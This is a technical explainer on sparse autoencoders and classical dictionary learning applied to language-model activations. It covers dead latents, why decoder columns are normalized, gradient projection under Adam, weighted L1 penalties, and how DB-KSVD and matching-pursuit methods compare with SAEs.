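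Training length also matters, but mainly when something can revive dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the number of latents. Going from 1 million latents to 34 million would then take about 9.5 times as many tokens for 32 times as many latents. With the same number active per input, the average latent would be trained on only 30% as many inputs.

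The 16-million-latent autoencoder ran out of compute before it converged, so its share of dead latents, 7%, might have fallen further. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, a wider dictionary did not measurably improve the accuracy of the sparsest autoencoders, possibly because training could not eliminate their dead latents.

Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for their largest run to minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute, which doesn't necessarily keep most latents alive. More steps alone might not have helped much, though, because their ReLU latents get no gradient once they are inactive on every input, and Bricken and colleagues associated longer training with more dead latents.

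A latent could also look dead because its feature is rare. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Even at 300 per token, spread evenly, each latent would fire about 90 times in the 10-million-token test. Mistaking rare latents for dead ones could therefore explain the 65% only if most latents fired far less often than average. Rarity is a bigger problem for learning features than for counting dead latents. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would appear only about 400 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder.

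The death rate can also be low when some latents have learned very little. TopK selects latents on every input, even if some still point in nearly random directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the trained encoder rows with their random starting values. Among latents that did not match a single neuron, the median cosine similarity was 0.48. In their million-latent dictionary, 895,000 latents were alive, but only 22,000 had a close match when they trained it again from a different random seed.

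## Why are dictionary columns held to a fixed length, and what did sparse autoencoders change?

A dictionary column has a direction and a length. Only the direction says anything about the data, because the coefficient can make up for any length. If training multiplies column $d_j$ by 10 and divides its coefficient by 10, the reconstruction stays the same:

$$(10\,d_j)\,\frac{\alpha_j}{10} = d_j\,\alpha_j$$

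Multiplying a dictionary column by 10 and dividing its coefficient by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty on that coefficient to a tenth. A ReLU autoencoder can do the same by dividing the latent's encoder row and bias by 10, which divides the activation by 10 on every input, and multiplying the decoder column by 10.

### What happens without a limit

Take the vector $x = (3, 4)$ again and the atom $(0.6, 0.8)$, which can represent it exactly with a coefficient of 5. If the atom has length $n$ instead of 1, the best coefficient under an L1 penalty gives a total loss of

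$$\frac{5\lambda}{n} - \frac{\lambda^2}{4n^2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 4.75 for an atom of length 1, 0.50 for length 10 and 0.05 for length 100. Lengthening the atom reduces the loss nearly to zero, even though the atom's direction is the same and the code still uses one atom.

A dictionary whose columns are all $n$ times too long behaves exactly like a unit-length dictionary with a penalty of $\lambda/n$ on every input. As the columns grow, the effective penalty shrinks, and the codes keep small coefficients that a penalty of $\lambda$ would have removed if the columns had unit length. Training also has no optimum to converge to, because making the columns longer always lowers the loss a little more.

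Gradient descent does find this escape route. When the coefficients are optimal for the current dictionary, each active atom satisfies $d_j \cdot r = \lambda/2$, where $r$ is the residual. The gradient step on the column is proportional to $\alpha_j r$, so it always has a component that lengthens the column. If $s$ is the average length of the atom's contribution to the reconstruction and stays roughly constant, the length after training time $t$ follows

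$$n^3 = n_0^3 + 3\lambda s\,t$$

where $n_0$ is the starting length. The growth never stops, but it slows down. An atom that starts at length 1 takes about 143 times as long to reach length 10 as it takes to reach length 2. A short experiment could therefore miss the problem.

### Gain control

The first well-known sparse coding algorithm for images already dealt with this. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16×16 patches of photographs. They adjusted the length of each atom, which they called its gain, so that every coefficient kept the same variance. Lengthening an atom shrinks its coefficient, so they lengthened atoms whose coefficients varied too much and shortened those whose coefficients varied too little. Aharon and colleagues describe this control of atom lengths in the same way.

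Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, called this kind of normalization "rather ad hoc" and explained why it is needed. Sparse coding can be read as a probabilistic model that generates an image by drawing coefficients from a distribution peaked at zero, multiplying them by the atoms and adding noise. The best dictionary is then the one that makes the observed images most probable. Computing that probability requires summing over all the codes that could have produced an image, which is intractable, so Olshausen and Field's algorithm uses only the most probable code.

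This shortcut removes the term that would have limited the length. A case with one dimension, one atom of length $n$ and almost no noise shows how. If the coefficients have a density proportional to $e^{-\beta|\alpha|}$, the log-probability of an input $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{\beta|x|}{n} - \log n$$

The first part is the penalty on the coefficient $x/n$, which favors a long atom. The second part favors a short atom, because a longer one spreads the same probability over a wider range of inputs. Together they are largest at $n = \beta|x|$ for a single input, or at $\beta$ times the average of $|x|$ for many inputs. Using only the most probable code leaves out the second part, so nothing stops the atom from growing.

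Olshausen also pointed to a possible fix, which is to treat each coefficient as uncertain, with a spread of $\sigma_j$. The cost then gains a term $\sigma_j^2\|d_j\|^2$, which grows with the length of the atom. In preliminary trials he still normalized the atoms, and he found no significant difference in the solution. Aharon and colleagues credit Lewicki and Sejnowski with an approximation of the full sum that makes the extra rescaling unnecessary, but suspect it is too limited to describe real data.

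### One limit for the whole dictionary, or one for each column?

Kreutz-Delgado, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Dictionary Learning Algorithms for Sparse Representation*, assigned the dictionary itself a prior probability. Aharon and colleagues describe two of the priors from this line of work. One requires the squares of all the dictionary's entries to sum to 1, and the other requires every column to have a length of 1.

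The whole-matrix constraint stops the overall growth, but columns can still differ in length. Aharon and colleagues note that short columns then tend to be underused, because they need larger coefficients, which incur a larger penalty. They say this led to the constraint on each column.

The remark connects the scale problem to the problem of unused atoms. Under an L1 penalty, an atom of length $n$ and direction $u_j$ gets a nonzero coefficient only if

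$$|u_j \cdot r| > \frac{\lambda}{2n}$$

where $r$ is what the other atoms leave unexplained. At a tenth of the usual length, an atom needs a match ten times as strong before the code uses it at all.

A fixed total also makes the columns compete for length. Suppose atom $j$ contributes a total length of $s_j$ to the reconstructions, summed over the data. Its coefficients then cost $\lambda s_j/n_j$, and minimizing the sum of these costs for a fixed total of the $n_j^2$ gives

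$$n_j \propto s_j^{1/3}$$

An atom used a thousand times less often than another ends up a tenth as long, so the penalty for each use is ten times as large. The atom will then be used even less and shrink further. This makes a dead atom more likely, but not inevitable.

Gain control has a stronger bias of this kind when the penalty is L1. If two atoms contribute equally strongly when active, their coefficients have equal variance only if each atom's length is proportional to the square root of how often it is used. The table compares the rules, including the weighted penalty that Anthropic adopted in 2024, for an atom used a thousand times less often than another.

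| Rule | Length of the rare atom, relative to the common one | L1 cost of each use, relative to the common one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance for every coefficient | 1/32 | 32 |
| Fixed total size of the dictionary | 1/10 | 10 |
| Length 1 for every column | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty weighted by column length | Any | 1 |

Olshausen and Field had less reason to worry about this because their experiment with 192 atoms used a logarithmic penalty, which rises slowly for large coefficients. Features in language data differ in frequency by far more than a factor of a thousand, so a rule that penalizes rare directions more heavily would be a poor choice for an SAE.

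### The sphere and the ball

The per-column constraint became standard, though algorithms differ in how they enforce it. K-SVD needs no extra step, because the singular value decomposition returns a new atom of length 1. The method of optimal directions does not constrain length during its update, so the columns must be normalized afterwards.

Mairal and colleagues instead require each column to have a length of at most 1. Each column then lies in a ball, which is a convex set, unlike the surface of a sphere. After updating a column, their algorithm shortens it only if its length exceeds 1.

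With an L1 penalty, limiting atoms to a length of at most 1 is enough. If an atom in use were shorter than 1, lengthening it and shrinking its coefficients would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. At the optimum, every atom in use therefore has length exactly 1, though unused atoms can be shorter. *Sparse Representation-Based Discriminative Metric Learning* gives the usual reason for the limit, to avoid very long atoms with very small coefficients.

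The L0 form of the problem doesn't create this incentive, because rescaling a coefficient never changes whether it is zero. Papers that use it often still constrain the columns. *Efficient Sum of Outer Products Dictionary Learning (SOUP-DIL)* (2015) uses columns of length 1 to avoid the scaling ambiguity, and *Extracting default mode network based on graph neural network*, a brain imaging paper, limits column length to 1 and caps the number of nonzero coefficients. In both papers, the column constraint picks one dictionary out of many that would fit the data equally well.

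Fixing the length also has practical uses. In *Simultaneous Codeword Optimization (SimCO) for Dictionary Update and Learning*, Dai, Xu and Wang (2012) agree that a dictionary's theoretical performance doesn't depend on its column lengths, but they still normalize the columns. Among their reasons is that their method adds a small penalty on the squared coefficients, which longer columns would reduce by allowing smaller coefficients, just as they would with an L1 penalty. They also use the size of the gradient to tell whether the algorithm has reached a minimum, and that size changes with column length.

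The remaining reason for fixing column length in dictionary learning is that the algorithms for computing codes depend on it. Suppose a dictionary contains the columns, or atoms, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest inner product with the input. For the vector $(3, 4)$, it picks $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose inner product is 5, over $(1, 0)$, whose inner product is 3. If $(10, 0)$ replaced $(1, 0)$, its inner product would be 30 and matching pursuit would pick it first, even though $(0.6, 0.8)$ alone can reconstruct the vector exactly.

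Dai and colleagues normalized the dictionary's columns after each update when they tested the method of optimal directions, because their preliminary simulations showed that the method could do much worse without this step. They give no figures for the difference.

### Why renormalizing clashes with Adam

Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of their SAEs' decoder columns at 1. At first they did this by rescaling every column after each optimizer step. Rescaling removes the part of the step that changed the length, but the corresponding part of the gradient still enters Adam's running averages.

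They fixed this by removing the unwanted part of the gradient before Adam sees it. For a column $d$ of length 1 with gradient $g$, each training step becomes:

1. Compute the component of the gradient along the column and subtract it, which leaves $g_\perp = g - (g \cdot d)\,d$.
2. Give $g_\perp$ to Adam in place of $g$, and let Adam update the column.
3. Rescale the column to length 1.

Suppose the column is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, and Adam's learning rate is 0.1. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate, against the sign of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. The gradient's component along the column is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$, and removing that component leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$.

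| | Raw gradient | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient that Adam receives | $(3, 1)$ | $(1.44, -1.08)$ |
| Column after Adam's step | $(0.5, 0.7)$ | $(0.5, 0.9)$ |
| Column after rescaling | $(0.58, 0.81)$ | $(0.49, 0.87)$ |
| Turn | 1.3° | 7.8° |

When Adam uses the raw gradient, 98% of the squared length of its update lies along the column, and the rescaling removes that part. Projecting the gradient first reduces the share to 2%. Some remains because Adam scales each coordinate separately, which tilts the update slightly back towards the column, so the rescaling in step 3 is still necessary.

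A higher learning rate could make up for a turn that is too small, but the raw step can also turn the column the wrong way. If the gradient is $(1, 3)$, both signs are still positive, so Adam again moves the column to $(0.5, 0.7)$. The projected gradient is now $(-0.8, 0.6)$, so the column should turn towards $(1, 0)$. The raw step instead turns it 1.3° away, which slightly raises the loss after the rescaling. With the projection, the column moves to $(0.7, 0.7)$, a turn of 8.1° in the right direction.

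Plain gradient descent hardly has this problem. It moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient, so the part of the gradient along the column mostly changes the column's length and barely affects how far it turns. With the gradient $(3, 1)$ and a step size of 0.01, the column turns by 1.06° without the projection and 1.03° with it.

Under an L1 penalty, the part of the gradient that lengthens a column doesn't average out over training. Even when the column points in the best possible direction, a longer one would allow a lower penalty, so the gradient updates keep lengthening the column and the rescaling keeps undoing the change. Without the projection to remove this part of the gradient, Adam's averages never settle to zero.

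Bricken and colleagues report only a "small but real" reduction in total loss from the projection. A large effect would have been surprising, because the columns in their autoencoders had 512 dimensions, compared with two in the example above, and most of a typical residual is perpendicular to any given column. The effect may have been visible only because the outward pull was persistent.

### Did optimization on the sphere already have this?

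The set of all vectors of length 1 is a sphere, and a standard way to optimize on a sphere is to remove the part of each step that points off the surface. Dictionary learning had used this idea for years. As Aharon and colleagues present it, the prior with unit-length columns leads to the update

$$d_j \leftarrow d_j + \eta\,(I - d_j d_j^\top)\,(X - DA)\,a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is row $j$ of the coefficient matrix $A$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the gradient step of Olshausen and Field with one extra factor. Multiplying a vector by $I - d_j d_j^\top$ subtracts its component along $d_j$, which is exactly what Bricken and colleagues do to the gradient.

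Dai and colleagues go further and never leave the sphere. They take a search direction $h_j$ for each column, make it perpendicular to the column, and then move along the great circle that starts in that direction:

$$\bar h_j = h_j - (h_j \cdot d_j)\,d_j, \qquad d_j(t) = d_j\cos(\|\bar h_j\|\,t) + \frac{\bar h_j}{\|\bar h_j\|}\sin(\|\bar h_j\|\,t)$$

The column has length 1 for every value of $t$, so no rescaling is necessary. A line search chooses $t$, the distance to travel.

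They also observe that flipping the signs of both an atom and its coefficients changes nothing, so the algorithm is in effect searching for a set of lines through the origin. SAEs lack this symmetry because their activations cannot be negative.

The projection therefore predates 2023, but SAEs use it for a different reason. The earlier algorithms used it for geometric reasons, and with small steps of plain gradient descent they could have rescaled the columns afterwards instead, with nearly the same result. In an SAE, the projection protects the optimizer's record of past gradients, which the classical updates didn't keep.

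The two settings also differ in how much of the gradient lies along each column and has to be removed. Without a penalty, SimCO refits the coefficients by least squares for every candidate dictionary. A least-squares fit leaves a residual perpendicular to every column it used, so the gradient for a column has no component along that column. An SAE's gradient does have such a component, both because of the L1 penalty and because the encoder only approximates the best coefficients.

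### Moving the length into the penalty

In April 2024, Anthropic stopped constraining the columns. Its researchers changed the penalty instead, so that each activation counts in proportion to the length of its decoder column:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\,\|d_j\|$$

They believed that this was the most important change they had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

The new penalty closes the loophole, as a short proof shows. Take any latent with encoder row $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and decoder column $d_j$, and any positive number $c$, and replace

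$$w_j \to c\,w_j, \qquad b_j \to c\,b_j, \qquad d_j \to d_j / c$$

The pre-activation becomes $c$ times as large on every input, and so does the activation $z_j$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cp) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ for positive $c$. The contribution to the reconstruction, $z_j d_j$, and the penalty term, $z_j\|d_j\|$, are both unchanged, so rescaling a latent has no effect on the loss.

From this it follows that the free and the constrained problem have the same minimum:

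1. If all columns have length 1, the weighted penalty equals the ordinary L1 penalty. Every constrained autoencoder therefore has the same loss in the free problem, so the free minimum cannot be higher.
2. Given any free autoencoder, set $c = \|d_j\|$ for each latent. All columns then have length 1, and the loss is the same, so the free minimum cannot be lower either.
3. If a column has length zero, its latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty. A column of length 1 with an encoder row and bias of zero does the same.

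Anthropic's researchers use the conversion from the second step in practice. After training, they rescale each autoencoder to an equivalent one with unit-length columns, which simplifies their analysis code. Without this rescaling, an activation of 2 could mean a strong contribution from one latent and a weak one from another.

As long as no column shrinks to zero, the unconstrained problem is the constrained one with an extra scale parameter per latent, which doesn't affect the loss. The equivalence therefore covers local minima as well as the best solution, and corresponding solutions have the same inactive latents. Removing the constraint gives the autoencoder no new abilities, so any benefit has to come from how training proceeds.

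The weighted penalty depends only on the product $z_j d_j$, which is latent $j$'s contribution to the reconstruction. K-SVD's update also fits this product, then sets the length of $d_j$ by convention.

### What changes during training

With the weighted penalty, the gradient for a decoder column on an input where the latent fires is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = z_j\,(\lambda u_j - 2r)$$

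where $u_j$ is the column scaled to length 1. Its component along the column is $z_j(\lambda - 2\,u_j \cdot r)$, which is zero when $u_j \cdot r = \lambda/2$. The pull on the activation vanishes at the same point. Once a latent fires at the right strength, nothing pushes its column to grow, and training needs no rescaling step that would work against Adam.

Short columns are also no longer at a disadvantage, because the condition for strengthening a latent, $u_j \cdot r > \lambda/2$, doesn't depend on column length. Under a plain L1 penalty, the threshold was $\lambda/(2n)$, which is higher for columns with a smaller length $n$. This caused the underuse that Aharon and colleagues described.

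Shorter columns can still turn faster, because Adam moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the column's length. At width 4,096 and Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, a step can be up to about 0.003 long. That can turn a column of length 1 by about 0.2° and one of length 0.1 by about 1.8°.

Anthropic's initialization gives each latent equal encoder and decoder vectors. At the suggested length of 0.1, a latent initially passes on only 1% of the input's component in its direction. The vectors would have to grow to length 1, while staying equal, for the latent to pass on the whole component by itself. New latents can therefore change direction quickly while they contribute little, and they become steadier as they grow.

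Plain gradient descent would keep the encoder and decoder in step during this growth. Because rescaling a latent doesn't change the loss, very small gradient steps leave the quantity

$$\|w_j\|^2 + b_j^2 - \|d_j\|^2$$

constant. With a tied start and zero biases it is zero, so the decoder column stays as long as the encoder row and bias taken together. Adam doesn't respect this rule exactly, since it scales each weight's step separately.

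These effects give each latent something like its own learning rate, high at first and lower once the latent becomes useful. They could explain why the change helped, but Anthropic's researchers neither give nor test this explanation. They also don't separate the effect of the new penalty from the effects of the recipe's other changes. They report only that the 2023 setup often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones when the dictionary was large.

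A direct test would be easy to interpret because the two versions have the same minimum. If everything else were equal, a difference in total loss would measure how well each one trains. Gao and colleagues used both methods but didn't compare them. Their standard setup has unit-length columns and the projected gradient, while their ReLU baselines on GPT-4 have free columns and the weighted penalty. They treat the two as alternatives, and an L1 autoencoder needs one of them because it could otherwise lower the penalty by making its activations arbitrarily small.

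### Does a TopK autoencoder need unit-length columns?

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty that longer decoder columns could lower, so Gao and colleagues describe normalizing the columns as optional. They still do it in all their TopK experiments because it slightly lowered reconstruction error in a test on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 latents, 32 of them active per input.

An autoencoder with free columns can represent everything that a constrained one can, since its columns can have length 1. It can also rank a latent with a modest contribution above one with a large contribution, because TopK ranks latents by their activations and ignores the lengths of their columns. If the constraint lowers the error despite removing options, it must make training easier.

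TopK's ranking could cause this, because it compares activations and ignores column lengths. Suppose only one latent can be active. Latent 1 has an activation of 2 and a column of length 1, so its contribution would have length 2. Latent 2 has an activation of 1 and a column of length 5, so its contribution would have length 5. TopK keeps latent 1. If latent 2 was the right choice for the input, training would have to correct this by changing the encoder, but latent 2 gets no gradient on inputs where TopK leaves it out.

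With unit-length columns, each activation equals the length of the latent's contribution, so TopK keeps the largest contributions. Matching pursuit needs normalized atoms for much the same reason. One could instead leave the columns free and rank the latents by $z_j\|d_j\|$, the quantity in Anthropic's penalty. Rescaling a latent would then not affect its rank, and the free and constrained versions would again have the same minimum. Gao and colleagues don't report trying this, so their test can't separate the benefit of a fairer ranking from other effects of normalization on training.

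## Do classical algorithms work on language model activations?

SAE papers often dismiss the older algorithms in a single sentence. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, write that K-SVD and the method of optimal directions "are not scalable to large language models". Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, call them "often prohibitively expensive" at this scale. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) makes the narrower point that classical methods can be slow when coding new data. All three present these claims as background, and none of the passages includes a timing.

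The claim is right for K-SVD as published. According to Valentin and colleagues, even later, faster versions had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of vectors. But their own version, DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD), shows that much of this limit came from the implementations.

### How DB-KSVD speeds up K-SVD

DB-KSVD still alternates between matching pursuit and refitting atoms with a singular vector. It changes four things:

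1. **Coding.** The program computes the inner products between all pairs of atoms, and between atoms and data, once per batch. Later rounds of pursuit only update these numbers.
2. **Atom updates.** Each of 128 workers refits a different atom from the same copy of the dictionary and codes. They exchange results before starting on the next 128.
3. **Singular vectors.** K-SVD needs only the leading one, so the program finds it with an iterative method, on a matrix whose size depends on the width of the activations and not on the number of vectors.
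4. **Data.** Each iteration uses a new batch of 65,536 vectors instead of the whole dataset.

The first change relies on a simple identity. If pursuit picks atom $d_j$ and its inner product with the residual $r$ is $c$, then

$$D^\top r \;\leftarrow\; D^\top r - c\,D^\top d_j$$

In the toy example from the first section, the inner products of $(3, 4)$ with the three atoms are 3, 4 and 5. Pursuit picks the third atom, whose inner products with the three atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The program then subtracts five times these values from 3, 4 and 5, which leaves three zeros, and it doesn't need the vector again.

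The second change is a compromise between updating atoms one at a time and updating them all in parallel, which Aharon and colleagues had found led to a worse solution. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD does 32 rounds, each updating 128 atoms in parallel, so each update doesn't account for at most 127 simultaneous changes to other atoms. Valentin and colleagues saw no significant loss in convergence speed.

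### How long does it take?

They trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, and on the smaller Pythia-160M. Each run used 40 batches, or 2.6 million vectors. The table gives the time for one batch of Gemma activations on a machine without graphics processors. The times for ordinary K-SVD are estimated from a smaller problem.

| Atoms | Active per vector | DB-KSVD | K-SVD (estimated) |
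|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 5 seconds | 18 hours |
| 4,096 | 40 | 11 seconds | 28 hours |
| 4,096 | 80 | 338 seconds | 44 hours |
| 16,384 | 20 | 17 seconds | 21 hours |
| 16,384 | 40 | 22 seconds | 36 hours |
| 16,384 | 80 | 42 seconds | 72 hours |

A full run with 4,096 atoms and 20 active per vector took about 8 minutes, while K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days. The case in the third row is slow because it has many active atoms in a small dictionary, so more vectors use each atom and the matrices to factor are wider.

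These times weaken the claim at moderate sizes. The ordinary TopK autoencoders that Mudide and colleagues used as a baseline had 24,576 latents on activations of width 768, not far from the sizes DB-KSVD handled. Zhao and colleagues needed 64 dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for Llama-3.1-8B. At the speed in the fourth row, 64 runs with half as many atoms each would take about 12 hours on one machine.

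The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. At that speed, one pass over the 820 million tokens that Mudide and colleagues used would take two and a half days, and one pass over the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would take 24 days.

### Results against sparse autoencoders

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. With 4,096 atoms on Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on everything except automated interpretability (how well a language model can describe what an atom responds to) and one of the sparse probing tests, which measure how well one or a few atoms can predict a labelled concept. DB-KSVD was also competitive with newer SAE designs, except on interpretability. Results for 16,384 atoms and for Pythia were similar.

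They also trained on 1.3 million image embeddings from DINOv2, a vision model. Here they used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both methods, so the test compares only the dictionaries. The table shows results for 4,096 atoms with 32 active.

| Model and method | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one atom | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S, TopK autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
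| DINOv2-S, DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B, TopK autoencoder | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

The comparison of variance explained favors DB-KSVD, because DB-KSVD learned its dictionary with matching pursuit while the autoencoder used a different encoder. Even so, the autoencoder's atoms were better at isolating single concepts. When a probe could combine five atoms, the gap on DINOv2-B shrank to 0.003 (0.972 against 0.969).

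Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are near the theoretical limit. Similar scores could also mean that both share a weakness, or that the benchmark can't distinguish them. *SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEBench scores vary a lot between training runs.

### Did DB-KSVD have unused atoms?

DB-KSVD starts from random columns scaled to length 1, and its updates keep them at that length, as in K-SVD. The paper describes no rule for replacing atoms and doesn't report how many go unused. Its good scores without replacement suggest that unused atoms weren't a serious problem at this size, but Simon and colleagues found that SAEs on language models often have few dead latents at this size too.

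The dataset was also too small to test rare features. A feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens, like many of the interpretable ones that Bricken and colleagues found, would appear about 26 times in the whole run and in fewer than half of the batches. DB-KSVD refits each atom to the current batch alone. If only one vector in a batch uses an atom, the atom becomes a copy of the part of that vector that the other atoms leave unexplained, and the information from earlier batches is lost. Gradient descent changes an atom only a little at each step, and the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues keeps running sums, so both can average over batches.

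With 4,096 atoms, Valentin and colleagues found a spike of near-duplicates, atoms almost perfectly aligned with another atom, especially when few atoms could be active. They think this overlap may explain the weaker interpretability scores. K-SVD's original rule against near-duplicates was meant for this case, but they instead split the dictionary into groups and fit each group to the residual left by the earlier ones, as Matryoshka autoencoders do. This made the atoms more distinct. With 16,384 atoms, the dictionary had relatively little overlap even without the groups, and the paper doesn't explain why.

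Duplicate atoms may harm reconstruction less under pursuit than under an SAE encoder. Suppose a dictionary contains two copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the input is $(3, 4)$ and two atoms may be active. A TopK encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder activates both copies at strength 5 and reconstructs $(6, 8)$, an error that training will tend to reduce. Matching pursuit picks one copy at strength 5, which leaves a residual of zero, so the other copy stays inactive. The duplicate takes up a place in the dictionary but doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't push it away from the first copy.

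*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that subtracting each chosen atom steers pursuit towards less redundant ones. This holds within one code, but different inputs can still use different copies of the same atom.

### Giving a trained dictionary a better search

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the decoders of trained SAEs as dictionaries and replaced the encoders with an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which computed new codes.

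Gradient pursuit picks atoms as matching pursuit does, but it also corrects the coefficients of the atoms it has already picked. Orthogonal matching pursuit does this with a full least-squares fit, which is slow on graphics processors, so gradient pursuit takes a single gradient step instead. If $S$ is the set of atoms chosen so far,

$$v = D_S^\top r, \qquad c = D_S\,v, \qquad \alpha_S \leftarrow \max\!\left(\alpha_S + \frac{r \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,v,\; 0\right)$$

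The fraction is the step size that lowers the error most, before the maximum removes negative coefficients. The algorithm has already computed $v$ while searching for the next atom, so the correction takes little extra computation.

At the same number of active latents, the new codes preserved more of the language model's performance than the SAE's own encoder did. Full pursuit also did better than keeping the encoder's choice of latents and optimizing only their strengths, so the improvement came partly from choosing different latents. Pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary, so the trained dictionary mattered as well.

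The experiment also separated the quality of the dictionary from the sparsity of the code. On a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per input, even when pursuit was limited to far fewer. With 20 active latents, this dictionary beat the one from an SAE trained to use about 20. The team found the same pattern when it used the original encoder and kept only the largest activations. This may be because an SAE with more active latents trains more of its dictionary columns on each input, which is also why Makhzani and Frey started training with a large $k$.

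It is less clear whether the new codes are as interpretable. For one latent the team examined, the two methods largely agreed on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones. Manual inspection of a few latents showed no obvious difference in quality.

### Training a dictionary without an encoder

Zhao and colleagues also use pursuit during training. They want to shrink a language model's key-value cache, which stores the vectors the model uses to attend to earlier text. In preliminary experiments, they found that SAE training was unstable because the encoder and decoder change together, and that reconstruction was worse when few atoms could be active. So they removed the encoder. A greedy pursuit computes each code, using each atom at most once, and training changes only the dictionary. This is roughly Olshausen and Field's loop with a different coding step.

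With 16 atoms per vector, the compressed cache took up a quarter of the space. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.61 with it on a set of long-text tasks, against 44.07 with the full cache. This is good evidence that pursuit codes preserve the information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the atoms are interpretable.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built the matching-pursuit SAE for interpretability in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Instead of an encoder matrix, it uses matching pursuit on the decoder columns. Costa and colleagues expected this to suit hierarchical concepts, since a later round can describe a detail after an earlier one has accounted for the general category. Users can also change the number of rounds after training, and each extra round improves the reconstruction.

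David Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, tried the design on Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. It reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents, but did notably worse at sparse probing, tested on more than 140 datasets. Although it was designed for hierarchies, it also had much more feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its role. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also reports that pursuit improves reconstruction without improving probing or reducing absorption.

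Training was also slow. Each round takes as much computation as one pass through an ordinary encoder, and the rounds have to run one after another. Chanin found that without a limit on the number of rounds, training could take over 100 hours on a GPU that trained a comparable SAE in about two hours.

### Why can better codes give worse features?

*SynthSAEBench* can test this directly because its true features are known. Matching-pursuit SAEs again reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. The benchmark then represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. As overlap increased, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the true features less well, whereas the other SAEs' reconstruction got worse.

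When directions overlap, every input has small accidental components along atoms for features it doesn't contain. A search can combine these components to lower the error, and training then adapts the atoms to make such combinations more useful. This is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's worry that iterative methods are too strong, though it comes from artificial data and from dictionaries with a quarter as many latents as features.

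A small amount of search may still help. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude found LISTA, a 2010 algorithm that refines a code over a few learned steps, and turned it into an SAE encoder. On the same benchmark, this and several other changes raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately latents detect the true features, from 0.88 to 0.97. Using more than three refinement steps increased the variance explained but made the latents follow the true features less well.

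The score of 0.97 matches probes trained on the true labels. It also weakens the argument that similar scores for DB-KSVD and SAEs reflect a theoretical limit, because the best standard SAE on this benchmark scored well below what was possible. On real language models, the LISTA encoder has had mixed results, and one setting that worked on artificial data seemed to fail.

### What would fail at millions of atoms?

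The largest DB-KSVD dictionary has 16,384 atoms. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, about a thousand times as many, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million, about two thousand times as many. The matching-pursuit SAEs and the cache dictionaries are only twice as large as the DB-KSVD dictionary.

DB-KSVD's fast coding step would be impractical with much larger dictionaries because it uses a table of inner products between atoms. The table takes about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 atoms, 4 terabytes for a million and a petabyte for 16 million. The program could instead compute each column as needed during pursuit, but each column would take as much computation as an encoder pass, which is already the main computation in a large TopK autoencoder. With 64 active atoms, coding would take about 64 such passes.

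Batches would also have to grow. With 16,384 atoms and 20 active per vector, an average atom is used by 80 vectors in each batch. Matching that with 16 million atoms would require a batch of more than 60 million vectors, and the current program handles at most a million at a time. Running sums like those of Mairal and colleagues might solve this second problem, but not the first. Classical algorithms therefore do scale to tens of thousands of atoms, but it is still plausible that they don't scale to tens of millions.

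### Which remedies does the encoder make necessary?

Tied initialization, starting biases, the pre-activation loss and the encoder reset in resampling all require an encoder, so they don't apply without one. AuxK also loses much of its purpose, because every round of pursuit after the first compares all the atoms with the current residual, including atoms that no input has used for a long time.

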